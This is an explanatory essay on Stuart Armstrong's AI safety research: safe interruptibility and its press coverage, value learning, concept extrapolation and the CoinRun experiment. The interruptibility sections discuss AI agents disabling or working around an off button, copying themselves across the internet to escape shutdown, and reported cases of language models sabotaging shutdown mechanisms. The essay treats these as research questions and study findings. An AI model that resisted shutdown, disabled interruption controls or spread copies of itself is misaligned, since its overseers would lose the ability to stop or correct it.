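Other reports explained the research reasonably well and then overstated the result. Motherboard, *Vice*'s technology site, correctly described the idea of a temporary change in behaviour but concluded that a safely interruptible AI "can always be shut down, no matter what". The proofs allow an agent to ignore some stop signals, and they don't cover whether the button's wiring works or whether a copy of the agent is running elsewhere. eWeek described the paper as a method for ensuring that future superintelligent systems "will not be capable of learning how to prevent interruption".

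Orseau and Armstrong had encouraged that reading. In their introduction, they mention the worry that a superintelligent agent would resist being shut down, and offer the ideal agent as a counterexample. This shows only that one such agent need not resist, so the agents people actually build still might.

The more careful reports were less exciting. Business Insider's *Google has developed a 'big red button'* included the authors' admission that "It is unclear if all algorithms can be easily made safely interruptible". Myers's article for the World Economic Forum, *Now scientists are building a 'kill switch' for Artificial Intelligence*, gave an accurate summary under a dramatic headline. Business Insider also noted that the researchers weren't immediately available for interview, which may help explain why so many articles quoted the abstract. In its June newsletter, MIRI (2016) described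 the coverage as "often hyperbolic". MIRI wasn't a neutral judge, since Armstrong was one of its research associates, but the headlines support its description.

Armstrong's account was much more modest. In the Oxford Martin School's *Researchers collaborate with Google DeepMind on artificial intelligence safety* (2016), he said that interruptibility "has applications for many current agents", especially when an agent should not learn from particular experiences in training. But he also linked the work to the problem of changing an agent's values, saying that interruptibility and the broader idea of corrigibility, an AI's disposition to let people correct it or shut it down, "allow such changes to happen without the agent trying to resist them".

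That goes further than the paper, which was about making an agent indifferent to interruptions of its everyday behaviour. MIRI distinguished this from making an agent indifferent to changes in its goals, which Armstrong and others had tackled in earlier work. A robot indifferent to being stopped for the rain might still resist an engineer who wanted to rewrite its goal.

He returned to off switches in an interview for *Can AI escape our control and destroy us?*, in Popular Science's Winter 2018 issue. The article reports his belief that people might eventually need a "big red off button", either a physical switch or a mechanism that shuts an AI down automatically if it escapes. According to the article, such a button would be hard to design because an advanced AI might prevent people from pressing it, press it out of curiosity and make itself useless, or have copied itself several thousand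 times across the internet. The last possibility is especially awkward for Armstrong, because he had argued that copying was one of the main ways an AI could become powerful.

### Whether an agent could foresee the button

The warehouse robot learns about interruptions by experiencing them. A more intelligent agent might not need to, because it could work out that its designers would want a way to stop it. *Utility indifference*, an article on the AI safety reference site Arbital, describes the general problem that an agent will, by default, resist being switched off if it understands that it would then achieve less of its goal.

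One commenter on LessWrong imagined an AI that reads the paper online and kills everyone in case they have installed a switch it doesn't know about. A defender of the paper replied that the approach assumes the AI knows everything about its off switch. The commenter answered that an AI could guess that a switch existed and work around as many kinds as possible. The defender replied that this kind of switch "is designed for the AI not to work around". Popular Science's *Google Considers Making A "Big Red Button" To Stop Dangerous A.I* similarly suggested that a sufficiently advanced AI could probably "read this study and remove the interruption policy".

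The paper partly answers this objection. An agent that evaluates its plans on the assumption that it will always carry out its own choices has no reason to disable the button, whether it learned about the button from experience or by reasoning. It scores a plan that includes smashing the button no higher than the same plan without that step, and may score it lower because smashing the button takes time.

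However, the answer works only for agents that evaluate their plans in this way. In Orseau and Armstrong's mathematics, the interruption mechanism is part of the agent, and the environment is everything else. But a real machine is part of the world it predicts. If it has an accurate model of its own hardware, it can predict that pressing the button will stop it, and include that in its plans. The proofs don't show how to build a highly intelligent machine that ignores such a prediction. An agent that doesn't care about interruptions also has no reason to protect the button, and might dismantle it for spare parts.

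The proofs also don't cover the disasters that Armstrong feared most. The results for Q-learning and Safe-Sarsa assume that the agent can get from any state to any other, which rules out irreversible events such as human extinction. The proof for the ideal agent drops this assumption, but it compares the agent with the best policy from the situation it has already reached. An agent could therefore do irreversible damage early on and still meet the definition.

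### Later tests

In *AI Safety Gridworlds* (2017), Jan Leike and colleagues at DeepMind turned the problem into a simple computer game. An agent had to reach a goal by crossing a square where an interruption stopped it half the time. It could earn more reward on average by taking a detour to a button that disabled the interruption, but the researchers wanted it to leave the button alone.

Leike and colleagues also compared how Sarsa and Q-learning respond when something changes the agent's policy. According to *How RL Agents Behave When Their Actions Are Modified* (2021), they found that Sarsa took the changes into account and Q-learning ignored them, as Orseau and Armstrong's analysis would suggest. They thought the difference between on-policy and off-policy learning might explain this. The 2021 paper disputes that explanation, because one on-policy generalisation of Sarsa eventually behaves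 like Q-learning. Safe-Sarsa supports the same conclusion, since it still learns the value of the agent's ordinary policy. An agent's response depends on whether the update uses the action the agent would have chosen or the one someone forced on it.

Since 2025, researchers have found that some language models will sabotage a shutdown mechanism in order to finish a task.

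## What he said about teaching human values to machines

The 2016 paper assumed that an agent's designers had already given it the right rewards. Armstrong later worked on how designers might find those rewards, or have a machine find them. He explained one plan on the Future of Life Institute podcast in 2019 and emphasized a different idea on AXRP in 2022. His company then tested part of that later idea in a video game.

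### Why behaviour doesn't reveal what people want

Armstrong told the podcast's host, Lucas Perry, that it was "mathematically completely impossible" to infer both people's goals and how well they pursue them from behaviour alone. This is a problem for inverse reinforcement learning, an obvious approach in which a machine watches people and works out what they are trying to achieve. Researchers call it "inverse" because the machine infers a reward from behaviour instead of learning behaviour from a reward. Because people make mistakes, the machine also has to infer how well they pursue their goals.

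He was referring to his own work. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, split a person into a reward function *R*, which scores what they do, and a planner *p*, which turns those scores into behaviour. The planner contains all of the person's rationality, biases and forgetfulness. Suppose someone who could have cake or salad takes the cake. At least three explanations fit:

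| Type of person | Value of cake | Value of salad | How they choose |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rational | 1 | 0 | Take the higher value |
| Anti-rational | −1 | 0 | Take the lower value |
| Indifferent | 0 | 0 | Take cake, whatever the values |

A helpful machine would serve cake to a person who wanted cake and salad to a person who wanted salad, even if the two behaved identically. Watching them for longer wouldn't show which was which, because reversing both the reward function and the planner leaves behaviour unchanged in every situation. Even when Armstrong and Mindermann assumed that the machine could predict everything a person would do, it couldn't tell which explanation was right. Whatever the machine did, it would fall short of the best result by at least half the largest possible shortfall under some reward function that fit everything it had seen.

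Scientists often choose between rival explanations by picking the simplest. Armstrong and Mindermann measured an explanation's simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces it, and found that picking the simplest didn't help. Two minus signs add almost nothing to a program's length, so the anti-rational explanation is about as simple as the rational one. The indifferent explanation is simpler than any realistic one, which has to describe both a person's goals and their particular biases. This part of the argument depends on the choice of programming language, and they called its main propositions "semi-formal". Armstrong's phrase on the podcast, "a rigorous result", describes the first part of the argument better.

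The remedy is to add assumptions about people that observation cannot supply. Armstrong and Mindermann pointed out that people often agree about who is behaving irrationally, so they must already share some of these assumptions.

### Building a utility function from partial preferences

Armstrong assumed that people's preferences are in their mental models, where they label imagined outcomes as good or bad. People can act against their preferences by mistake or lie about them, so their actions and statements can mislead. But when people lie about what they want, they are usually picturing something different from what they say.

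Armstrong's plan builds on partial preferences, which a person holds inside a small mental model of one situation. For example, someone going to the cinema may want to take a friend. The model contains the film, the two people and almost nothing else, so it gives no general rule about when that person wants company. Armstrong planned first to find many such preferences, mainly through neuroscience. If researchers think a pattern of brain activity represents hunger, for instance, they can test this by checking whether the pattern predicts eating.

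The second part was to combine a person's preferences, which requires a common scale. Armstrong was using one that gives the best outcome a score of 1 and the average outcome 0. Suppose someone rates the cinema with a friend at 10, the cinema alone at 6 and staying at home at 2. Subtracting the average, 6, from each rating and dividing by 4, the gap between the best rating and the average, gives scores of 1, 0 and −1. The machine multiplies each preference's scores by how strongly the person feels about it, then adds the results. Armstrong told Perry that he had found no scale with all the formal properties he wanted.

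People can change this procedure through their meta-preferences, or preferences about their own preferences. A person may want both cake and a thinner body, and want the second wish to count for more. According to *Some Comments on Stuart Armstrong's "Research Agenda v0.9"*, a sympathetic response to the plan, the machine starts with the most abstract level of preferences and updates its procedure after finishing each level.

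Armstrong described human values as contradictory, changeable, manipulable and underdefined, and said the first three were "relatively easy to deal with". Few preferences are exact opposites, so a weighted sum can usually satisfy each in part. Designers can handle changing values by choosing which preferences to start from, such as a person's present ones. He was less reassuring about manipulation, saying people could combat it "to some extent", including when the AI was doing it.

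Underdefined values are harder because there may be no preference to find. Armstrong gave the example of an elected leader who starts to behave like a dictator. People know that they should resist tyranny and put up with bad governments until the next election, but this leader is partly a tyrant and partly a bad elected leader. A more extreme example was a species bred to strongly want slavery but not enjoy it. People's objections to slavery depend on it being involuntary and on people usually enjoying what they want, so their intuitions about this species conflict. A powerful AI could create many situations like these. Armstrong therefore advised against futures in which moral categories break down, but he didn't advise against great change. He thought a future like *Star Trek* would be fine, because its writers built it from concepts that people already have.

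### Why he wanted a utility function but distrusted moral perfection

Armstrong wanted the result to be a utility function mainly because he wanted it to be stable. He described a diner who swaps chocolate mousse for cherry pie and cherry pie for maple pie. If the diner also prefers mousse to maple pie, the swaps could go on forever. Most people notice the loop and stop, but where they stop depends on the order of the offers.

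Perry objected that wanting to avoid this was itself a preference, and that somebody might like their choices to depend on the order of events. Armstrong replied that a utility function could include that preference too, and could even represent a strict moral code by giving 1 to obeying every rule and 0 to breaking any. This answers Perry but weakens the original argument. If a utility function can represent almost any behaviour, requiring one rules out very little, and the stability comes from deciding to fix people's values at some point.

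Armstrong distrusted reflective equilibrium as a goal for human values. People reach this state by revising their preferences and principles until they are all consistent, and many philosophers would rather let people improve their values this way before machines learn them. Armstrong objected that very simple values are easy to make consistent, and that a mind's values could change greatly before they became consistent. He imagined a version of himself who keeps wanting to be more compassionate. This "Mahatma Armstrong" comes to value insects as much as humans, then rocks as much as humans, and finally gets rid of humans because they damage mountains. Each step looks like an improvement to him at the time. Armstrong proposed requiring every later version to satisfy the first one's idea of compassion.

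Perry suggested that this just favoured whoever a person happened to be now. Armstrong accepted that it was a choice, but said any alternative also needed a criterion. Enough pressure could turn him into a Nazi, he said, and he wouldn't want to endorse that future self's preferences today. Perry also observed that an evil person's values would produce an evil utility function. Armstrong had only a partial answer, which applied when combining many people's values. He would leave alone a wish to beat someone at chess, but not a wish to lower them into boiling acid, and he admitted he didn't know exactly where to draw the line.

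Perry's most serious challenge drew on *The Bitter Lesson*, an essay by the computer scientist Rich Sutton. Sutton argued that AI methods that use large amounts of computation had repeatedly beaten methods built on human expertise, which suggests that Armstrong's carefully designed categories might be wasted effort. Armstrong replied that those successes came on problems where researchers could measure success, such as winning a game. With values, he said, "there is no ideal outcome to compare with." The lack of an ideal outcome is a good reason to doubt that more data would be enough, but it also makes his own method hard to test. He could say only that researchers should experiment and judge the results by their present values.

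Perry quoted Armstrong's written estimate that there was a 10% chance the plan could work as designed and a 95% chance that some of its ideas would help other approaches. Armstrong expected most people to reject any set of values a computer presented to them as their own, simply because a computer had produced it. He also had no full account of how moral learning differs from random drift in values.

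### Extending a concept to new situations

By 2022 Armstrong was focusing on the underdefined part of the problem. In a question-and-answer session that March, he repeated Aligned AI's founding claim that extending values from one context to another was "necessary and almost sufficient" for making AI act as people intend.

He explained the idea on AXRP's *Concept Extrapolation with Stuart Armstrong*. Model splintering happens when the features used to define a goal stop occurring together. Concept extrapolation is the attempt to extend the goal to that new situation. In his main example, an AI is rewarded for pictures of smiling people with the word "happy" written on them, but not for pictures of frowning people labelled "sad". The AI then learns to change the words. A frowning face labelled "happy" has only one of the two features that had always appeared together, and the old rewards don't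 show which one mattered. Armstrong wanted the AI to notice this and produce both possible goals instead of settling on the easier one.

An AI also has to know which features are worth separating. Armstrong described images of one handwritten digit above another, both zeros or both ones. People see the top digit and the bottom digit as two features, but a computer could use hundreds, such as the upper-left curve of a zero. If the AI then sees many unlabelled pictures of a zero above a one, it learns that the top and bottom digits can differ. Pictures that mixed the left half of one digit with the right half of another would suggest a different division. The new images come without reward information, but they show which interpretations the AI has to choose between.

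Armstrong's moral example was the path from "all men are created equal" to votes for women. The men who wrote those words didn't intend this result, but Armstrong saw "a relatively straight line" and called it a successful extrapolation. Most people now would agree, but the change helped form the values they are judging by, and many people in 1776 would have called it a mistake. Armstrong acknowledged the general problem that deciding whether a concept has extended well is itself a value judgement.

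### Filan's blockchain objection

AXRP's host, Daniel Filan, asked how an AI could cope when the world always contains something new. For example, the Bitcoin blockchain, a public record of transactions, reaches a new length almost every day. Filan wants a high bank balance, but his past behaviour fits equally well with wanting a high balance until the blockchain reaches a certain length and a low one afterwards.

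Armstrong agreed that splintering was "constantly happening" and that there were a huge number of possible extrapolations. He thought far fewer were acceptable, and that an AI could compromise between those. One of his suggestions was to "take a log of them and sum them". For example, if one future scores 100 on liberty and 1 on freedom from pain, and another scores 40 on each, the first has the higher simple total, 101 to 80. The second ranks higher when base-10 logarithms of the scores are added, by about 3.2 to 2, because a very low score greatly reduces that total. The method fits Armstrong's belief that most people want neither a world without art nor a world without people.

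However, the method can't settle Filan's example, where anything good under one interpretation is bad under the other. Negative numbers have no ordinary logarithm, and Armstrong conceded that compromise doesn't really work between directly opposed values. He called it "more a placeholder than a full method".

His main reply was that an AI should ignore a reversal unless there is some hint of one in the person's behaviour or statements. He also suggested that odd extrapolations would tend to cancel out, because for every version in which a value flips there is another in which it doubles. But they would not cancel exactly. If the normal value is 1, the flipped value −1 and the doubled value 2, the average is two-thirds, so the value keeps its direction but loses a third of its strength. If the AI considers only the normal and flipped versions, the average is zero, as Filan pointed out.

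An AI's conclusions about people's values depend on which possibilities it takes seriously before it starts, and Armstrong proposed several ways to choose these. The AI could prefer simple values, notice that people's other values don't suddenly reverse, and consider that most people would say they don't want theirs to. He recognised that using such statements as evidence required an assumption about how words relate to values. This is consistent with his 2017 paper, but it means that designers would have to put some human judgement into the system from the start.

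### How this differs from corrigibility

Filan also asked how concept extrapolation related to corrigibility. Armstrong described corrigibility as an extrapolation of one concept, the "well-intentioned assistant", to an AI far more capable than any human assistant. But he thought the usual methods worked differently, by replacing an agent's utility function and trying to prevent the bad incentives that this creates. His earlier work on making agents indifferent to such changes took this approach. With concept extrapolation, the agent has a rule from the beginning for how its values should develop as it learns. Its changes of mind should then look, in hindsight, like an agent updating its beliefs on new evidence.

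This would be more elegant, but it would offer less protection. People want a corrigible AI partly in case they have made a mistake, and the rule for extending values could itself be wrong. Armstrong told Perry in 2019 that corrigibility could also benefit from some knowledge of human values.

Much of Armstrong's case on the AXRP podcast was a research proposal. He said he strongly believed that an AI trained on videos of happy people could fairly easily identify actual human happiness as a possible goal, although "produce more videos like these" would fit its training better. He called asking a person to choose between the candidate goals "just the current stopgap", because the harder task was getting the right goal onto the list. He gave 40% odds that a formula could define wireheading, which is when an agent takes control of its reward signal instead of doing what the reward was meant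 to encourage. He had written a general mathematical account of model splintering, but wasn't sure it was useful for anything except thinking.

### The CoinRun test

In *CoinRun*, Armstrong, Maranhão and colleagues (2023) applied the idea to a simple platform game. An agent starts on the left and is rewarded only for reaching a coin while avoiding lava and monsters. During training, the coin is always at the far right, so "get the coin" and "go right" earn the same reward. In the test, the coin can be anywhere. An agent that skilfully runs past it shows goal misgeneralisation, meaning it remains competent in a new setting but pursues an unintended goal.

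Armstrong and colleagues trained a standard agent on 100,000 levels. An agent using their own method, ACE (Algorithm for Concept Extrapolation), also explored 50 of the new levels without receiving any rewards. ACE compared these levels with the training data and produced two candidate reward functions, which corresponded to going right and getting the coin. A "prudent" version pursued the average of the two. In the full version, a person looked at one typical high-scoring image for each candidate and picked the right reward function, and the agent then trained on the new levels with that reward function. The researchers tested the agents on 50,000 levels.

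| Agent | Help from the new levels | Got the coin | Points above baseline |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline, which moves or jumps right at random | None | 55.50% | – |
| Standard agent | None | 59.13% | 3.63 |
| Prudent ACE | Images without rewards | 65.42% | 9.92 |
| ACE | Images without rewards, and one human choice | 71.70% | 16.20 |

Armstrong and colleagues described the full version as a more than fourfold improvement, which is true of the last column. But ACE reduced failures by just under a third, missing the coin on 28% of levels compared with 41% for the standard agent. They didn't report how an agent trained with real rewards on the new levels would have done, so it is unclear how many of the remaining misses came from the wrong goal and how many from lava and monsters. The best evidence that ACE had changed its goal comes from individual levels. In one, both agents passed the coin,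 but ACE went back for it while the standard agent kept jumping against the right-hand wall.

The paper's title, "Solving Goal Misgeneralisation", implies that the problem is solved, and its conclusion suggests that the method "could scale to a full solution", but one simple game is weak evidence for that. The abstract also states that ACE used no new reward information in the new environment. This is true only of the prudent version, because telling an agent which of two rewards is correct surely counts as information about reward.

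The publicity made stronger claims. In Aligned AI's press release, *AI Alignment Lab Achieves Major Milestone in Step Towards Agentic AI*, Gorman called the result "a seismic shift for countless industries". Neither the release nor Kahn's article in *Fortune* mentions the human choice. Kahn's article says instead that ACE tests its two hypotheses against the new data, but those data contained no rewards, so they couldn't show which hypothesis was right. Kahn also attributed the 59% score to the "previous best AI software", although it came from the standard agent that Armstrong's team had trained for comparison. He was more cautious about the achievement's importance, writing that it mattered "if it holds up in real-world testing". Armstrong told Kahn that he had seen good progress with about 25 examples and was aiming for none, so that an AI would find the right goal the first time it encountered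 something unfamiliar.

Few outsiders commented on the research. Kahn quoted only the company's two founders. The press release quoted John Sviokla, co-founder of the advisory firm GAI Insights, who called the research "a critical step forward". The most useful outside comment is in a footnote to the paper, where an author of the original CoinRun misgeneralisation study confirmed that the scoring method was reasonable, though different from that study's. There appears to be no independent replication, and ACE being proprietary makes replication difficult. The underlying idea isn't unique to Aligned AI. Other researchers had already trained sets of models to rely on different features and then chosen between them, although Armstrong and colleagues knew of no earlier use in reinforcement learning.

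### Where the problem stands in 2026

Armstrong still thinks this is the central problem, and now calls the missing ability value generalisation. His *Value generalisation Theory of Change* (2026) proposed a new research programme or company to develop it in three steps. An AI would first recognise that a situation is unfamiliar in a way that matters to its values, then work out which features are relevant, and finally reach a good decision and improve it with feedback.

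In 2026 Armstrong warned that teaching machines to extend human values would probably make them more capable in general, whereas making them more capable probably wouldn't improve their values. Aligned AI had been less worried about side effects in its press release, which denied any trade-off between safety and capability. Despite his concern, Armstrong favoured a company over an academic project, partly because a company could keep dangerous results private. He suggested giving an independent ethics board ownership of the company's inventions, but admitted that the board's power would be "theoretical rather than real" if the staff could easily leave and continue the work elsewhere.

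Armstrong also claimed that language models lack the human ability to generalise strongly and will probably never develop it, but he added that his plan didn't depend on this. The case for the plan rests more on a difference between facts and values. Observation can reveal errors in an AI's picture of the world, but there is no comparable way to check whether the AI has extended "suffering" correctly to a new kind of mind.

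Researchers at large AI companies now study a version of the same problem in language models, which already have a concept of a coin and usually interpret people correctly. They study whether good behaviour learned in some situations carries over to others. In 2026 OpenAI trained models on conversations that rewarded traits such as admitting uncertainty, staying open to correction and applying standards fairly. The models also improved on separate tests of deception and of cheating for reward, and they became harder to push into bad behaviour, though the researchers had not yet isolated the reasons. OpenAI presented the traits as a starting point for experiments and left it to wider public deliberation to decide which values AI should ultimately have.
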